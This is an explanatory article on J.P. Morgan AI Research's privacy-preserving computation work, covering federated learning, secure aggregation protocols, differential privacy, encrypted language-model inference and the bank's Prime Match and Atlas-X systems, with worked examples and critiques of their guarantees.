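# J.P. Morgan AI Research on privacy-preserving machine learning and federated learning

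## The lab, its data problem and the basic privacy tools

J.P. Morgan AI Research is the artificial intelligence laboratory of the US bank JPMorgan Chase. Part of its work is on private computation, which means learning from customer and transaction data without exposing the data to whoever runs the computation or sees its result.

The lab dates from 2018. Sanoke Viswanathan, then chief administrative officer of the corporate and investment bank, thought too little fundamental AI research dealt with financial markets. His examples of neglected areas were market simulation and time-series prediction, according to WatersTechnology's *JPMorgan to Invest in AI, Tackle Privacy Concerns*. So the bank hired Manuela Veloso, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, who was to report to Viswanathan, according to PYMNTS. In *Why AI research really matters* (2026), Veloso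 told the research firm Evident that she started alone and had a team of more than 100 within a few years. By Evident's count, JPMorgan published nearly 40% of all papers produced during Veloso's time there by the 50 banks whose AI work Evident tracks.

Veloso has since left. *JP Morgan AI research founder and head departs* (Xiao, 2026) dates the announcement to a LinkedIn post of February 19, 2026. The trade publication Risk.net also covered the exit in its *People* column, which named no successor and said the bank had declined to comment. A JPMorgan advertisement for a cryptography post places AI Research inside the bank's Chief Data & Analytics Office. The head of that office, Teresa Heitsenrether, is also leaving and will retire at the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan AI Chief, Longtime Trader Exits After Four Decades* (2026). Evident sees a wider shift behind such moves,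 in which banks still hire academics but now expect them to publish less and build more.

Veloso divided the lab's team among seven "pillars", one of which was Secure and Private AI. JPMorgan lists privacy, cryptography, secure multi-party computation and federated learning under that heading, and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) under another, Data & Knowledge. It also lists "AI to Liberate Data Safely" as one of the lab's goals.

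Much of the cryptography comes from AlgoCRYPT, a "center of excellence" within the lab, which JPMorgan set up for research in cryptography and secure distributed computation. One of its cryptographers is Antigoni Polychroniadou, whose papers and talks recur throughout this work. She earned her doctorate at Aarhus University under Ivan Damgård and was then a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, according to the Simons Foundation's *Antigoni Polychroniadou, Ph.D*. Her colleague Karthikeyan says he works there on federated learning, secure aggregation and multi-agent systems.

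Outsiders often credit the lab with the work of two other units. One is Kinexys, formerly Onyx, the bank's blockchain business. It develops commercial products in areas such as payments, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan’s Blockchain Division Co-Head Mallela Leaves Bank* (2026), and runs its own privacy pilots. The other is Global Technology Applied Research, a research group known mainly for quantum computing. It is easily confused with the lab because it has a Blockchain & Privacy team under Shaltiel Eloul. JPMorgan says the team builds prototypes from blockchain cryptography, graph models and machine learning. Staff also move between the units. AllMind AI's *JPMorgan Chase overhauls quantum computing leadership, poaches State Street executive* reported that Rob Otter, a former head of Onyx, had replaced Marco Pistoia as head of Global Technology Applied Research.

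### Data in silos

A large bank keeps its records in silos, separate stores divided by business line and country, and other firms hold the rest of the relevant data. In *Building Trust at the Frontier*, a slide deck on the group's work, Polychroniadou lists internal data controls and regulation, such as laws that require data to stay in its country of origin, among the obstacles to combining this data. She then asks how a bank with labelled credit card transactions in several regions should train one fraud model on all of them.

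A fraud model trained in one region learns only from the fraud that happened there, so its training data may contain no examples of a scheme that is common in another country. A model trained on one firm's data has the same limitation. Byrd and Polychroniadou (2020), in *Differentially Private Secure Multi-Party Computation for Federated Learning in Financial Applications*, point out that fraudulent purchases benefit none of the lawful parties to a transaction, so even competitors have a reason to cooperate. But no firm wants to hand over its full transaction history, and the law often forbids it.

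Byrd and Polychroniadou have three objections to the obvious remedy of copying everything into a central database: the institution may lack the authority to move the data, the data's owner may object, and a breach would expose everyone's data at once. Their example of a breach is ai.type, a keyboard app that uploaded personal data from its users' phones to one database. Security researchers got into it and obtained the names, email addresses and passwords of 31 million users.

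### Federated learning

Federated learning sends the model to the participants instead of collecting their data in one place. These participants, called clients in the literature, may be phones, branches, subsidiaries or whole banks. Byrd and Polychroniadou describe a version that repeats the following steps.

1. Each client trains a local model on its own data.
2. Each client sends the weights of its model (the numbers that training has adjusted) to a central server.
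3. The server averages the weights into one shared model.
4. The server returns the shared model to all clients.
5. Each client resumes training from the shared model, and the loop repeats until the model stops improving.

No transaction record leaves its silo, but this solves only part of the privacy problem. The weights are computed from the records, and someone can sometimes work backwards from the weights to recover them.

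A small calculation shows how. Byrd and Polychroniadou use logistic regression, a simple model that gives every feature of a transaction a weight and adds up the results. Write $x$ for the list of features, $y$ for the label ($+1$ for fraud, $-1$ for no fraud) and $w$ for the weights, which start at zero. Training reduces the loss $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$ in small steps of size $\alpha$. If a client has a single transaction and takes a single step, its new weights are

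$$w = \frac{\alpha}{2}\,y\,x,$$

which is the transaction itself, multiplied by a constant. A server that receives this update can read off every feature up to scale. Real clients have many records and take many steps before they send anything, and this blurs the picture without making it safe. The US standards agency, in NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, notes that trained models can leak whole images and snippets of text from their training data, and cites work by Carlini and colleagues, who extracted social security numbers from language models.

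So the server should not see individual updates. It needs only their average, and cryptography can give it the average alone.

### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result while learning nothing else about each other's inputs. Parties $P_1,\dots,P_n$ hold private inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and want to compute $(y_1,\dots,y_n)=f(x_1,\dots,x_n)$. A protocol is secure if each party $P_i$ learns only $y_i$. Cryptographers showed in the 1980s that such a protocol exists for any computation, but general-purpose protocols can be slow, and much of the later research is on fast protocols for particular tasks.

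Finding an average privately takes especially little computation. Byrd and Polychroniadou explain the method with employees who want to know their average salary without revealing their own. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla earn 50, 60 and 70 thousand dollars. Each pair first agrees on a large random number that the third person does not know. Ana and Ben choose 500, Ana and Carla choose 200, and Ben and Carla choose 300. In each pair, one person adds the number to their salary and the other subtracts it from theirs.

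- Ana announces 50 + 500 + 200 = 750.
- Ben announces 60 − 500 + 300 = −140.
- Carla announces 70 − 200 − 300 = −430.

Each announcement looks like noise, but every random number is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel in the sum. The sum is 180, which gives the exact average of 60.

Secure aggregation works the same way, with model weights in place of salaries and a server in place of the announcements. The server can compute the total of the updates but not any single update. Byrd and Polychroniadou build on a protocol of this kind by Bonawitz and colleagues. The shared model is identical to the one ordinary averaging would produce, so the added privacy doesn't reduce accuracy, but it does require extra communication and computation.

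The guarantee depends on how the participants behave. Byrd and Polychroniadou assume a semi-honest adversary, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees and may pool its knowledge with others. Protecting against a malicious party, which might send false values or drop out at a chosen moment, requires stronger protocols.

Even when the computation is carried out perfectly, its result can reveal private data. Once the average is public, Ben and Carla can multiply it by three, subtract their own salaries and find that Ana earns 50 thousand, all without breaking any encryption. The same collusion works on model weights in federated learning. If all clients but one cooperate, they can recover the last client's exact model and then attack it as described above.

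### Differential privacy

Closing this gap means changing the answer. Differential privacy is a guarantee, obtained by adding random noise, that one record has little influence on what comes out. Take any two data sets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in a single record. A randomized procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is $\epsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $T$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_1)\in T]\;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_2)\in T].$$

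The parameter epsilon sets the strength of the privacy guarantee, and a smaller epsilon means more privacy. When epsilon is 0.1, the factor $e^{\epsilon}$ is about 1.105. If an output has a 20% probability when a given record is in the data, its probability must stay between about 18.1% and 22.1% when another record replaces that one. Someone who sees the output can therefore tell very little about which of the two records was in the data.

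The definition has two limits that matter for a bank. First, it permits learning about people in general, so a model may still find that a certain pattern of purchases indicates fraud and apply that to a customer whose data it never used. Second, the guarantee applies to a single record. If a customer has made 50 transactions and each counts as one record, the factors multiply. At epsilon 0.1, the combined factor for the customer's whole history is $e^{5}$, or about 148, which is close to no guarantee. An epsilon value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a record.

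How much noise a given epsilon requires depends on the sensitivity of the computation, the most that one record can change the result. For a numerical query $q$,

$$\Delta=\max_{D_1\sim D_2}|q(D_1)-q(D_2)|,$$

where the maximum runs over all pairs of data sets that differ in one record. The standard recipe, the Laplace mechanism, adds a random number from the density

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{2\lambda}e^{-|x|/\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\Delta}{\epsilon}.$$

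This distribution has a sharp peak at zero with tails on both sides, and its scale $\lambda$ is the average size of the noise. To prove that it works, let the true answers on the two data sets be $a$ and $b$. The densities of publishing any value $v$ are proportional to $e^{-|v-a|/\lambda}$ and $e^{-|v-b|/\lambda}$, and their ratio is at most $e^{|a-b|/\lambda}\le e^{\Delta/\lambda}=e^{\epsilon}$.

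Differential privacy distorts averages much more for small groups than for large ones. If salaries are capped at 200,000 dollars, changing one salary among three employees can shift the average by almost 67,000 dollars. At epsilon 0.1, the noise then has a scale of about 667,000 dollars, which makes the published average useless. Among 10,000 employees, changing one salary shifts the average by at most 20 dollars, so the noise has a scale of 200 dollars, which hardly anyone would mind.

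For federated logistic regression, Byrd and Polychroniadou use a sensitivity formula from earlier work by Jayaraman and colleagues. The sensitivity is 2 divided by the product of the number of clients, the size of the smallest client data set, and the strength of regularization, a penalty that keeps weights small. Having more clients, or more data at the client with the least, reduces the noise needed for the same epsilon.

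### Input privacy and output privacy

NIST distinguishes input privacy from output privacy. Input privacy means that nobody sees the data that go into a computation, and secure multi-party computation provides it. Output privacy limits how much anyone can learn about individuals from the finished model, and differential privacy is its strongest known form. Neither tool can replace the other, because even perfectly encrypted updates can produce a model that has memorized a customer's details, and adding noise to the final model doesn't protect raw updates that the server saw during training.

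Byrd and Polychroniadou combine noise with masking. Each client adds noise to its weights, masks the noisy weights with the pairwise random numbers, and then sends them to the server. The masks prevent the server from seeing any single client's noisy weights, so it sees only a noisy total. If all the other clients collude against one, they can recover only its noisy weights, whereas without the noise they could compute the exact ones.

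They call the combined system "fully private", which is too strong. If everyone else colludes against one honest client, only the noise that client added protects it, because the others know their own noise and can subtract it. NIST describes a design in which each participant adds only a little noise, enough in total for the shared model. This keeps the model accurate and protects against a malicious server if all participants add their share correctly. But if all the others collude, only the victim's small share of noise remains, so its privacy guarantee is weaker. Readers can't assess a claim that a system "uses differential privacy" without knowing the epsilon, the size of the record and the number of colluders it allows for.

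The noise also affects some models far more than others. NIST reports that logistic regression and decision trees often stay highly accurate under differential privacy, while large neural networks need more noise and can become much less accurate. One workaround is to train first on public data without noise, then add noise only in a final round of training on the private data. This looks feasible in fields with plenty of public data, such as NIST's examples of language and image recognition, but public data on card transactions is harder to find.

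## Federated learning and encrypted models: proofs, simulations and benchmarks

In 2020, Byrd and Polychroniadou ran a fraud-detection test that is one of the lab's early results in this field. Their protocol uses pairwise masking, as in the salary example, except that the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock.

Suppose banks 1, 2 and 3 hold model weights of 12, 30 and 25 and keep only the last two digits of any result. Banks 1 and 2 share the mask 71, banks 1 and 3 share 45, and banks 2 and 3 share 88. In each pair, the lower-numbered bank adds the mask to its weight and the other subtracts it from its own.

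- Bank 1 sends 12 + 71 + 45 = 128, which becomes 28.
- Bank 2 sends 30 − 71 + 88 = 47.
- Bank 3 sends 25 − 45 − 88 = −108, which becomes 92.

The total is 167, which wraps around to 67, the same as 12 + 30 + 25. With wrap-around, a random mask makes every value from 0 to 99 equally likely, so one bank's masked number gives the server no information about the original.

Each pair of banks agrees on masks through the server, using Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Each bank publishes a number computed from a secret, then combines its secret with the other bank's number, which gives both the same key. The server relays the numbers but can't compute the key. One exchange is enough for the whole training run, because a pseudorandom generator (an algorithm that expands a short random seed into a long stream of random-looking numbers) supplies new masks every round.

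Byrd and Polychroniadou tested this on a public Kaggle data set of 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. They simulated 100 to 500 clients on one machine. In each of 30 rounds, every client drew 1,000 training transactions at random. About 18% of such draws contain no fraud, so a client could learn little on its own.

A model that never flags fraud would be right 99.8% of the time on this data. The researchers therefore scored the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for such a model and 1 for a perfect one. At an epsilon of 0.0005 or more, the protected models did about as well as models trained without protection, regardless of the number of clients. With 200 clients, performance fell sharply once epsilon went below 0.00005. For clients spread around New York City, the simulated time for a full run was about 4 seconds with 100 clients and 17 seconds with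 500.

All the clients drew similar data from the same pool, so the test doesn't cover the case that motivates the work, in which banks in different regions see different kinds of fraud.

### When the other clients collude

Those epsilon values look extremely strong, but collusion weakens them. Byrd and Polychroniadou don't calculate by how much, so the calculation below applies their formulas to one weight in one round.

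Each client draws Laplace noise with scale

$$\lambda=\frac{2}{n\,k\,c\,\epsilon},$$

where $n$ is the number of clients, $k$ the number of records at the smallest client and $c$ the regularization constant. With 100 clients, 1,000 records each and an epsilon of 0.00005, the scale is $0.4/c$. If 99 clients collude, only the honest client's own draw of noise still hides its weight. One record can change that client's weight by up to $2/(kc)=0.002/c$, a hundred times more than it can change the average of all 100. Against the colluders, the guarantee is therefore

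$$\epsilon'=\frac{0.002/c}{0.4/c}=0.005,$$

a hundred times looser than the stated one.

An epsilon of 0.005 is still very small, but it protects a single transaction, not the client's fraud model, which a bank might well consider a trade secret. At this setting, Byrd and Polychroniadou measured an average size of 0.62 for the honest client's first weight and 0.38 for the noise added to it. At an epsilon of 0.0005, where accuracy was safe for every number of clients, the noise would shrink tenfold to about 0.04, and the colluders would know the weight almost exactly.

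The stated epsilon is also only nominal, even without collusion, because the clients' independent noise partly cancels when the server averages their updates. With 100 clients, the average has about a tenth of the noise that the formula specifies.

Two years later, *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (Byrd, Mugunthan and colleagues, 2022) had the clients supply noise to one another. For each weight, every client sends every other client two masked noise terms through the server, which shuffles and re-randomizes them. The recipient secretly picks one term from each pair and adds it to its weight. The senders subtract the masks from their own uploads, so the masks cancel in the total and the noise remains. No client knows how much noise its own weight carries, and the senders don't know which terms the recipient picked. The shared model gets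 the same amount of noise as before, but colluding clients can no longer subtract the noise they contributed.

Byrd and colleagues tested the attack with 100 clients, 99 of them colluding, over 1,000 rounds at an epsilon of 0.0005. Under the older protocol, the colluders' estimates explained 89% of the variation in the honest client's true weight. Under the new one, estimates from the best of four attack strategies explained 16%. The researchers also simulated up to 5,000 clients that learned to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Under strong privacy, useful predictions required many clients. At an epsilon of 0.00001, the Matthews coefficient was 0.005 with 100 clients and 0.423 with 500.

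The protection depends on the server's shuffle. If the server joins the attack, for example by creating fake clients until only one client is real, the protocol needs a more secure shuffle that Byrd and colleagues had not implemented. The protocol also fails if a client drops out partway through. They recommend it for organizations and data centers, which stay online more reliably than phones.

### OPA: one message per participant

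Dropouts are a problem for any scheme whose masks must cancel. If Bank 3 in the example goes offline before sending, the server adds 28 and 47 and gets 75. The true sum of the other two weights is 42, and the extra 33 comes from Bank 3's masks. Bonawitz and colleagues repair the sum by having the remaining clients help reconstruct the missing masks, which takes extra rounds of messages.

Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2024), in *OPA*, a paper later accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, drop the requirement that masks cancel. OPA stands for One-shot Private Aggregation, and it combines two tools. One is a pseudorandom generator $G$ whose outputs add up when its seeds do:

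$$G(s_1+s_2)=G(s_1)+G(s_2).$$

The other is Shamir secret sharing, which hides a secret as the value of a random polynomial at zero and gives each member of a group another point on the curve. Members can recover the polynomial, and hence the secret, if enough of them combine their points, but they learn nothing about the secret from too few. If each member adds up their own points for several secrets, the results are points for the sum of the secrets.

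A round of OPA works as follows.

1. The server sends out the current model and names a temporary committee, chosen at random from the clients. In the tests it had 50 members.
2. Each client trains on its own data, draws a new seed, expands it into a mask as long as its update, and sends the server the masked update.
3. Along with the update, the client sends one share of its seed for each committee member, encrypted so that only that member can read it.
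4. The server works out which clients' messages arrived complete and forwards their shares to the committee.
5. Each committee member adds up the shares it receives and sends the server the result.
6. The server combines at least 34 of these results into the sum of the seeds, expands that into the sum of the masks, and subtracts it from the sum of the masked updates.

A client that drops out before step 2 is missing from the sum, and no repair is needed. The committee's work doesn't grow with the size of the model, because the committee handles only seeds.

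The generator multiplies the seed, a list of 2,048 numbers, by a public matrix and rounds the result. Before rounding, the outputs for several seeds add up to the output for the sum of those seeds. Rounding protects the seed, which anyone could otherwise recover by solving linear equations. The security proof relies on the standard assumption, called learning with rounding, that the rounded equations are hard to solve. Rounding also makes the sum slightly wrong, so clients scale up their inputs to leave room for the error.

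OPA needs a committee because, if clients sent one message and the server could do the rest alone, the server could compute the sum with and without a particular client and subtract to find that client's input. Honest committee members answer only once per round. To unmask two different sums, the server would need 68 answers from 50 members, so at least 18 of them would have to cheat by answering twice.

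Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou report that earlier protocols need seven or eight rounds of messages, while OPA needs one from each participant. This comparison slightly overstates OPA's advantage. The seven-round count is for Flamingo, an earlier protocol from the group, and includes four setup rounds. OPA also has two stages, because the committee has to wait for the clients.

The security proof requires that corrupt and absent members together make up less than a third of the committee. If 1% of all clients are corrupt and 1% of members drop out, the probability that a random committee of 50 breaks this condition is at most about 5 in 100,000. Over 1,000 rounds with a new committee each time, the probability that at least one committee breaks it is at most about 5%. A committee of four banks could tolerate only one corrupt or absent member. Clients must also sign their messages. Otherwise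 a malicious server could replace every message except one with an encrypted zero, and the sum would be the remaining client's update.

Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou timed OPA against older protocols with 1,000 clients, using a laptop-class Apple chip and a simulated network. The total times include communication.

| Protocol | Server | Client |
|---|---|---|
| OPA | 0.31 s | 0.04 s |
| Bell and colleagues | 10.1 s | 0.15 s |
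| MicroSecAgg | 16–19 s | over 2 s |
| Bonawitz and colleagues | 71.3 s | over 5.7 s |

Each client in this test contributed a single number, whereas even a small neural network has thousands of weights. With 1,000 numbers per client, OPA's server was still the fastest, but Flamingo's clients were faster than OPA's when there were few clients. The simulated network had base delays of 21 to 100 microseconds, typical of machines in the same place. Longer delays, such as those between cities, would probably favor OPA because it needs fewer rounds of communication.

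Accuracy hardly changed, as expected, since the masks are removed from the sum. On the census data, ordinary federated learning reached 82.85% after 50 rounds and OPA reached 82.38% after 10. OPA also stayed close to unprotected training on the card-fraud data and three sets of images. These tests therefore check whether converting the weights to whole numbers, which the cryptography requires, reduces accuracy.

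Karthikeyan has since contributed OPA to Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning. According to Flower's *Secure aggregation, one shot*, the module trained a model on the Kaggle fraud data with ten clients and ran faster than the 2019 state of the art. Flower gives no timings, and 2019 is an old baseline. Polychroniadou claims in her slides that the group's protocols outperform Google's and that Amazon uses them. The simulations give the first claim some support, but the slides offer no evidence for the second and don't name the Amazon product.

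### Other protocols and dishonest clients

The group has designed several other aggregation protocols. In MicroSecAgg, the server has to solve a discrete logarithm to recover the sum, which is feasible only when the inputs are small. Flamingo picks a random set of clients as "decryptors" that remove the masks over many rounds. LERNA lets ordinary clients send just one message per round, but it relies on a fixed committee of about 16,000 members that holds shares of every client's keys. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou estimate that, with 20,000 clients, LERNA needs more than 1,300 rounds to make up for its large setup overhead compared with OPA.

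They also compare OPA with Willow, a protocol from Google researchers in which clients also send only one message. Willow's clients send less data, because their messages don't grow with the size of the committee. But its committee stays fixed, needs a two-round setup and takes part in two rounds of decryption. This account of Willow comes from a competitor and includes no timings.

In all of these designs, a malicious client can send a false update to spoil the model, and masking makes this harder to notice. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou describe proofs that an OPA client could use to show that its message is well formed, but they have not implemented them. When such a check fails, the protocol stops, so one bad client could halt training.

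*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan, Guo and Polychroniadou, 2025) lets training continue when clients cheat. Every client proves that it computed its message correctly, and the server leaves out those whose proofs fail. A cheating client can then only misreport its data within a permitted range. Armadillo takes three rounds regardless of the number of clients. ACORN-robust, the closest earlier system, takes three to four times as many and is up to 8.9 times slower at computing a sum. However, Armadillo's privacy proof holds only for a semi-honest server, whereas OPA's also covers a malicious one. Yiping Ma worked on Armadillo at the University of Pennsylvania and as an intern at the lab.

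Some security proofs treat a hash function as a random oracle, an idealized random function whose outputs the proof may set after the fact. Ma and colleagues also argue that a protocol with such a proof can't make clients prove that they computed those outputs correctly. This seems to affect OPA. Its proof against a malicious server is of this kind, and its check for correct masking leaves out the hash-based mask. So it's unclear whether OPA can protect against a malicious server and malicious clients at the same time.

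### Adding noise across rounds

Secure aggregation also needs differential privacy because an exact sum can still leak private information. However, differential privacy adds noise, which accumulates over hundreds of training rounds and damages the model.

A trusted server can reduce the noise that builds up in the model by reusing noise across rounds. Suppose it adds noise $z_1$ to the first update and $z_2-z_1$ to the second. The model after two rounds then contains only $z_2$, whereas independent noise would have left $z_1+z_2$. However, each draw of noise must be larger, because one person's data now affect a whole series of protected totals. The matrix mechanism is a method for finding a good compromise between cancelling more noise and keeping each draw small.

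The trick requires someone to remember $z_1$. If clients add the noise themselves to avoid trusting the server, the clients from round 1 may be gone by round 2. *DMM* (Distributed Matrix Mechanism; Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou, 2024; published at ICML 2025) solves this by having each group of clients pass its noise and updates to the next group as secret shares. Corrupt and absent clients together must make up less than half of each group.

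On a next-word prediction task, DMM was 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method without a trusted server, and about as accurate as methods that use one. With groups of 64, resharing in the lighter version requires 25 megabytes of communication per client per round, compared with 11.4 gigabytes for a naive method. The version with optimal noise still requires 4.68 gigabytes, which a bank could manage but is a lot for a phone.

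DMM protects everything a client contributes during training, which is a much stronger guarantee than protecting a single record. That guarantee makes sense when each client is a person. But if the clients were five banks, hiding one bank's entire contribution would take so much noise that the model would probably be useless. Bienstock and colleagues tested DMM on text and handwriting, but not on financial data.

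### Language models on encrypted text

If a bank uses a cloud provider's language model to summarize customer documents, the provider would see the documents, and federated learning doesn't prevent this. Fully homomorphic encryption does, by letting a computer without the key calculate on encrypted numbers. The bank encrypts its text, the provider runs the model on the encrypted text, and only the bank can decrypt the answer.

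Common homomorphic encryption schemes support only addition and multiplication, so programmers must replace a language model's other functions with polynomial approximations. Each multiplication also uses up some of the encrypted number's capacity for further calculation, and restoring it requires a step called bootstrapping, which takes a lot of computation.

De Castro, Escudero and colleagues, including Polychroniadou and Veloso, moved these calculations to graphics processors in *EncryptedLLM* (2025). They ran an encrypted forward pass of GPT-2 more than 200 times faster than on an ordinary processor. A forward pass is the calculation that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). A survey, *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025), reports that the approximations reduced accuracy only slightly on three standard language benchmarks. *EncryptedLLM* describes a faster implementation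 and better approximations for an existing model, although Polychroniadou says in slides that the group "invented a new LLM".

Encrypted models can still be slow after a 200-fold speedup. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), which presents a different system, reports that the smallest GPT-2 took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and 544 seconds for each token after that on one Nvidia H100, a data center chip. At this rate, a 200-token summary would take more than 31 hours. *ROSETTA* (2026) reports 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per token, excluding the prompt, for models up to Llama-3-8B. Systems that encrypt only the private part of a prompt can generate a token in seconds.

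GPT-2 dates from 2019 and would be a poor choice for summarizing financial documents. Banks now use far larger models for this work, and these models produce many tokens per second on unencrypted text.

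## Systems in production and pilots between banks

J.P. Morgan uses two of the lab's privacy systems in its business with hedge funds. Prime Match matches buy and sell orders, and Atlas-X adds noise to a list of securities that the bank sends out. These systems are not federated learning because they don't train a model. The bank's best-documented federated learning pilot with other banks, Project AIKYA, comes from Kinexys and has so far used only synthetic data.

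### Prime Match

A hedge fund that wants to buy a large block of shares has good reason to keep its plan secret, because traders who find out can buy first or raise their asking prices. If the fund wants a million shares at $50 each, a price rise of 0.5% before it starts buying would cost it an extra $250,000.

A bank can match a fund that wants to buy a stock with one that wants to sell it, so that neither has to use the public market. But both funds have to tell the bank what they want to trade. J.P. Morgan also sends selected funds an axe list, which shows the securities and quantities the bank wants to buy or sell. The list partly reflects other funds' recent trades. Some funds asked the bank to leave their trades out, which left fewer shares to match.

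*Prime Match* (Polychroniadou, Asharov and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that looks for matches between orders without first revealing them. It went live in September 2021. It can compare a fund's orders with the bank's inventory or with another fund's orders. If fund A wants to buy 100 shares of a stock and fund B wants to sell 200, they can trade 100, the smaller quantity. The difficulty is finding the smaller quantity without letting anyone see the two orders.

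The protocol compares the numbers digit by digit in binary, where 200 is 11001000 and 100 is 01100100. At the first digit where they differ, the larger number has a 1. A formula in Polychroniadou's slides turns this into a search for a zero. Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the digits of the two numbers, counted from the left, and compute for each position

$$c_i = 1 - a_i + b_i + \sum_{j<i} r_j\,(a_j-b_j),$$

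where the $r_j$ are random numbers. With $a=200$ and $b=100$, the first result is $1-1+0=0$. In all later positions the sum contains a random number, so another zero is very unlikely. With the two quantities swapped, the first result is 2 and no zero appears. A zero therefore means that $a$ is larger.

The two funds and the bank carry out this calculation as follows.

1. Each fund splits every digit of its quantity into two random-looking shares that add up to the digit. It keeps one share and sends the other to the other fund, encrypted, through the bank.
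2. The funds agree on random numbers that the bank doesn't know. Each fund applies the formula to the shares it holds, which takes no further messages because the formula is linear in the digits.
3. Each fund multiplies its results by further shared random numbers, puts them in a shared random order and sends them to the bank.
4. The bank adds the two lists and looks for a zero. All the other entries are random, so it learns which quantity is smaller but not by how much.

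If there is a match, the trade goes ahead at once. A fund enters 0 for every stock it doesn't want to trade, and a comparison with 0 produces no match. Polychroniadou and colleagues write that no information is revealed in that case. The published fund-to-fund protocol seems to reveal a little, because the bank also learns whether the two quantities are equal. The bank can therefore distinguish two zeros from a zero and a real order. If there is a real order, it would know that one fund wants to trade the stock, and in which direction, but not how much.

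In tests, Prime Match processed about 10 symbols (stocks) per second, which is far too slow for high-frequency trading, but funds already took a few minutes to answer an ordinary axe list. In production, matching two funds against the bank's inventory took 137 seconds for 1,000 symbols and 22 minutes for 5,000. Matching starts at 10 and 40 minutes past each hour. Polychroniadou and colleagues write that it never finishes later than 55 minutes past, but a 5,000-symbol run that started at 40 past would finish after that.

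About 10 funds take part in Prime Match each day. The team spent six months demonstrating a prototype to almost 20 hedge funds. The funds didn't want to install software or communicate with other funds, so Prime Match runs in a web browser, which encrypts the orders on the fund's own computer.

### Does the bank have to be honest?

The funds also asked for protection against parties that deviate from the protocol, not just semi-honest ones. Prime Match provides this protection against other funds by requiring each fund to commit to its order in advance and then prove that it is using the same numbers in the matching.

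The system assumes that the bank is semi-honest. All messages pass through the bank and the funds don't know each other's identities, so a malicious bank could pose as the second fund. If it entered a huge sell order for every stock, the smaller quantity would always be the real fund's entire order. Polychroniadou and colleagues reply that funds generally trust the bank, and that a highly regulated bank won't risk its reputation by cheating. They also have a comparison protocol that withstands a malicious bank, but it requires the funds to communicate directly or authenticate each other.

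Their reply is partly convincing, especially since matches are binding and the bank would have to honor its fake orders. But regulation and reputation only deter cheating that someone might detect. The bank also supplies the web page that encrypts the orders, and an altered page could send the bank the orders unencrypted. Prime Match protects funds when the bank runs the software as designed. Neither a curious employee nor a hacker who copies the server's records can then look up the size of an unmatched order.

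### Atlas-X

Atlas-X, by contrast, requires nothing from the funds. The bank still sends out its axe list but adds noise to the quantities. The noise mainly protects "concentrated" funds, which hold more than half of the bank's total position in some stock. Without the noise, competitors could see what such a fund is trading from changes in the listed quantity.

*Atlas-X Equity Financing* (Polychroniadou, Cipriani and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 60 hedge funds receive the same list every day. The funds can keep old lists and compare them, which makes it harder to choose the noise, and two simple methods for choosing it both work badly.

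- **Fresh noise on each day's quantity.** If the true quantity changes slowly, a fund can average several lists and cancel most of the noise. The privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of lists.
- **Noise on each day's change.** The bank adds noise to the change since the previous day and publishes the running total. Each change receives noise only once, but the noise accumulates, and after 30 days the total contains 30 random draws.

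Atlas-X improves on the second method by grouping days into windows. During a window, it adds noise to each daily change. When the window ends, it replaces these noisy changes with one noisy total for the window. With 20-day windows, the list contains 19 draws of noise on day 19, one on day 20 and 11 on day 30. Each daily change affects only two noisy numbers, its own and the total for its window, so the privacy loss for one day's change is at most twice epsilon.

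The researchers simulated many settings using the bank's real inventory data, and the trading desk then chose an epsilon of 0.3, a period of 30 days and windows of 20 days. These windows are longer than the theory recommends, because the error is lowest when the window is near the square root of the period, or about 5.5 days here. Five-day windows would have kept the list to nine draws at most.

In the simulations, publishing the noisy list cost the bank about $1 per asset per day compared with publishing the true one. Including the most concentrated fund's positions earned it about $4.40 more per asset per day than leaving them out. For a list of 5,000 assets, the bank would lose about $5,000 a day by adding noise and gain about $22,000 a day by including the fund's positions.

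To measure leakage, the researchers simulated a competitor who guesses that the fund bought a stock if the listed quantity fell, and sold if it rose. Including the fund's positions made this guess right about 3 percentage points more often over one or two weeks, and about 6 points over one day. The guess uses only two lists, so a competitor who combined the full history with regulatory filings and market gossip might do better.

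Leaving the fund off the list wouldn't hide its trades either. The researchers simulated a list without noise that excluded one concentrated fund. For 80% of the 600 assets they studied, the guess was still right at least 90% of the time, because other funds were making similar trades.

### What the Atlas-X guarantee covers

At the production setting, the theorem gives an epsilon of 0.6 for a change on one day, so one day's trade can change the probability of any published series of lists by a factor of at most 1.8. But a fund building a large position may trade every day for weeks. Polychroniadou and colleagues don't calculate the protection for such a fund, but under the standard rule for groups of records, the epsilons add up. A fund that trades on all 30 days gets an epsilon of 18, which allows a factor of about 66 million and is practically no guarantee.

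The researchers' stated aim was to make a list that includes a concentrated fund's positions statistically indistinguishable from one that doesn't. The theorem doesn't establish this for a fund that trades often, so the evidence that Atlas-X protects such a fund comes from the simulations.

There may also be a problem with the proof. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, and Polychroniadou and colleagues write that they set its bounds from each stock's average daily trading volume, which is public. But their formula for the noise uses

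$$\lambda=\frac{\text{largest recent change}-\text{smallest recent change}}{\epsilon},$$

where the changes are those in the bank's true axe, which is private. Differential privacy can fail when the amount of noise depends on private data. If nobody has traded a stock since the window began, this formula gives no noise at all and the listed quantity stays still. When a fund then trades, the quantity starts to jump, and everyone on the mailing list can see that something happened.

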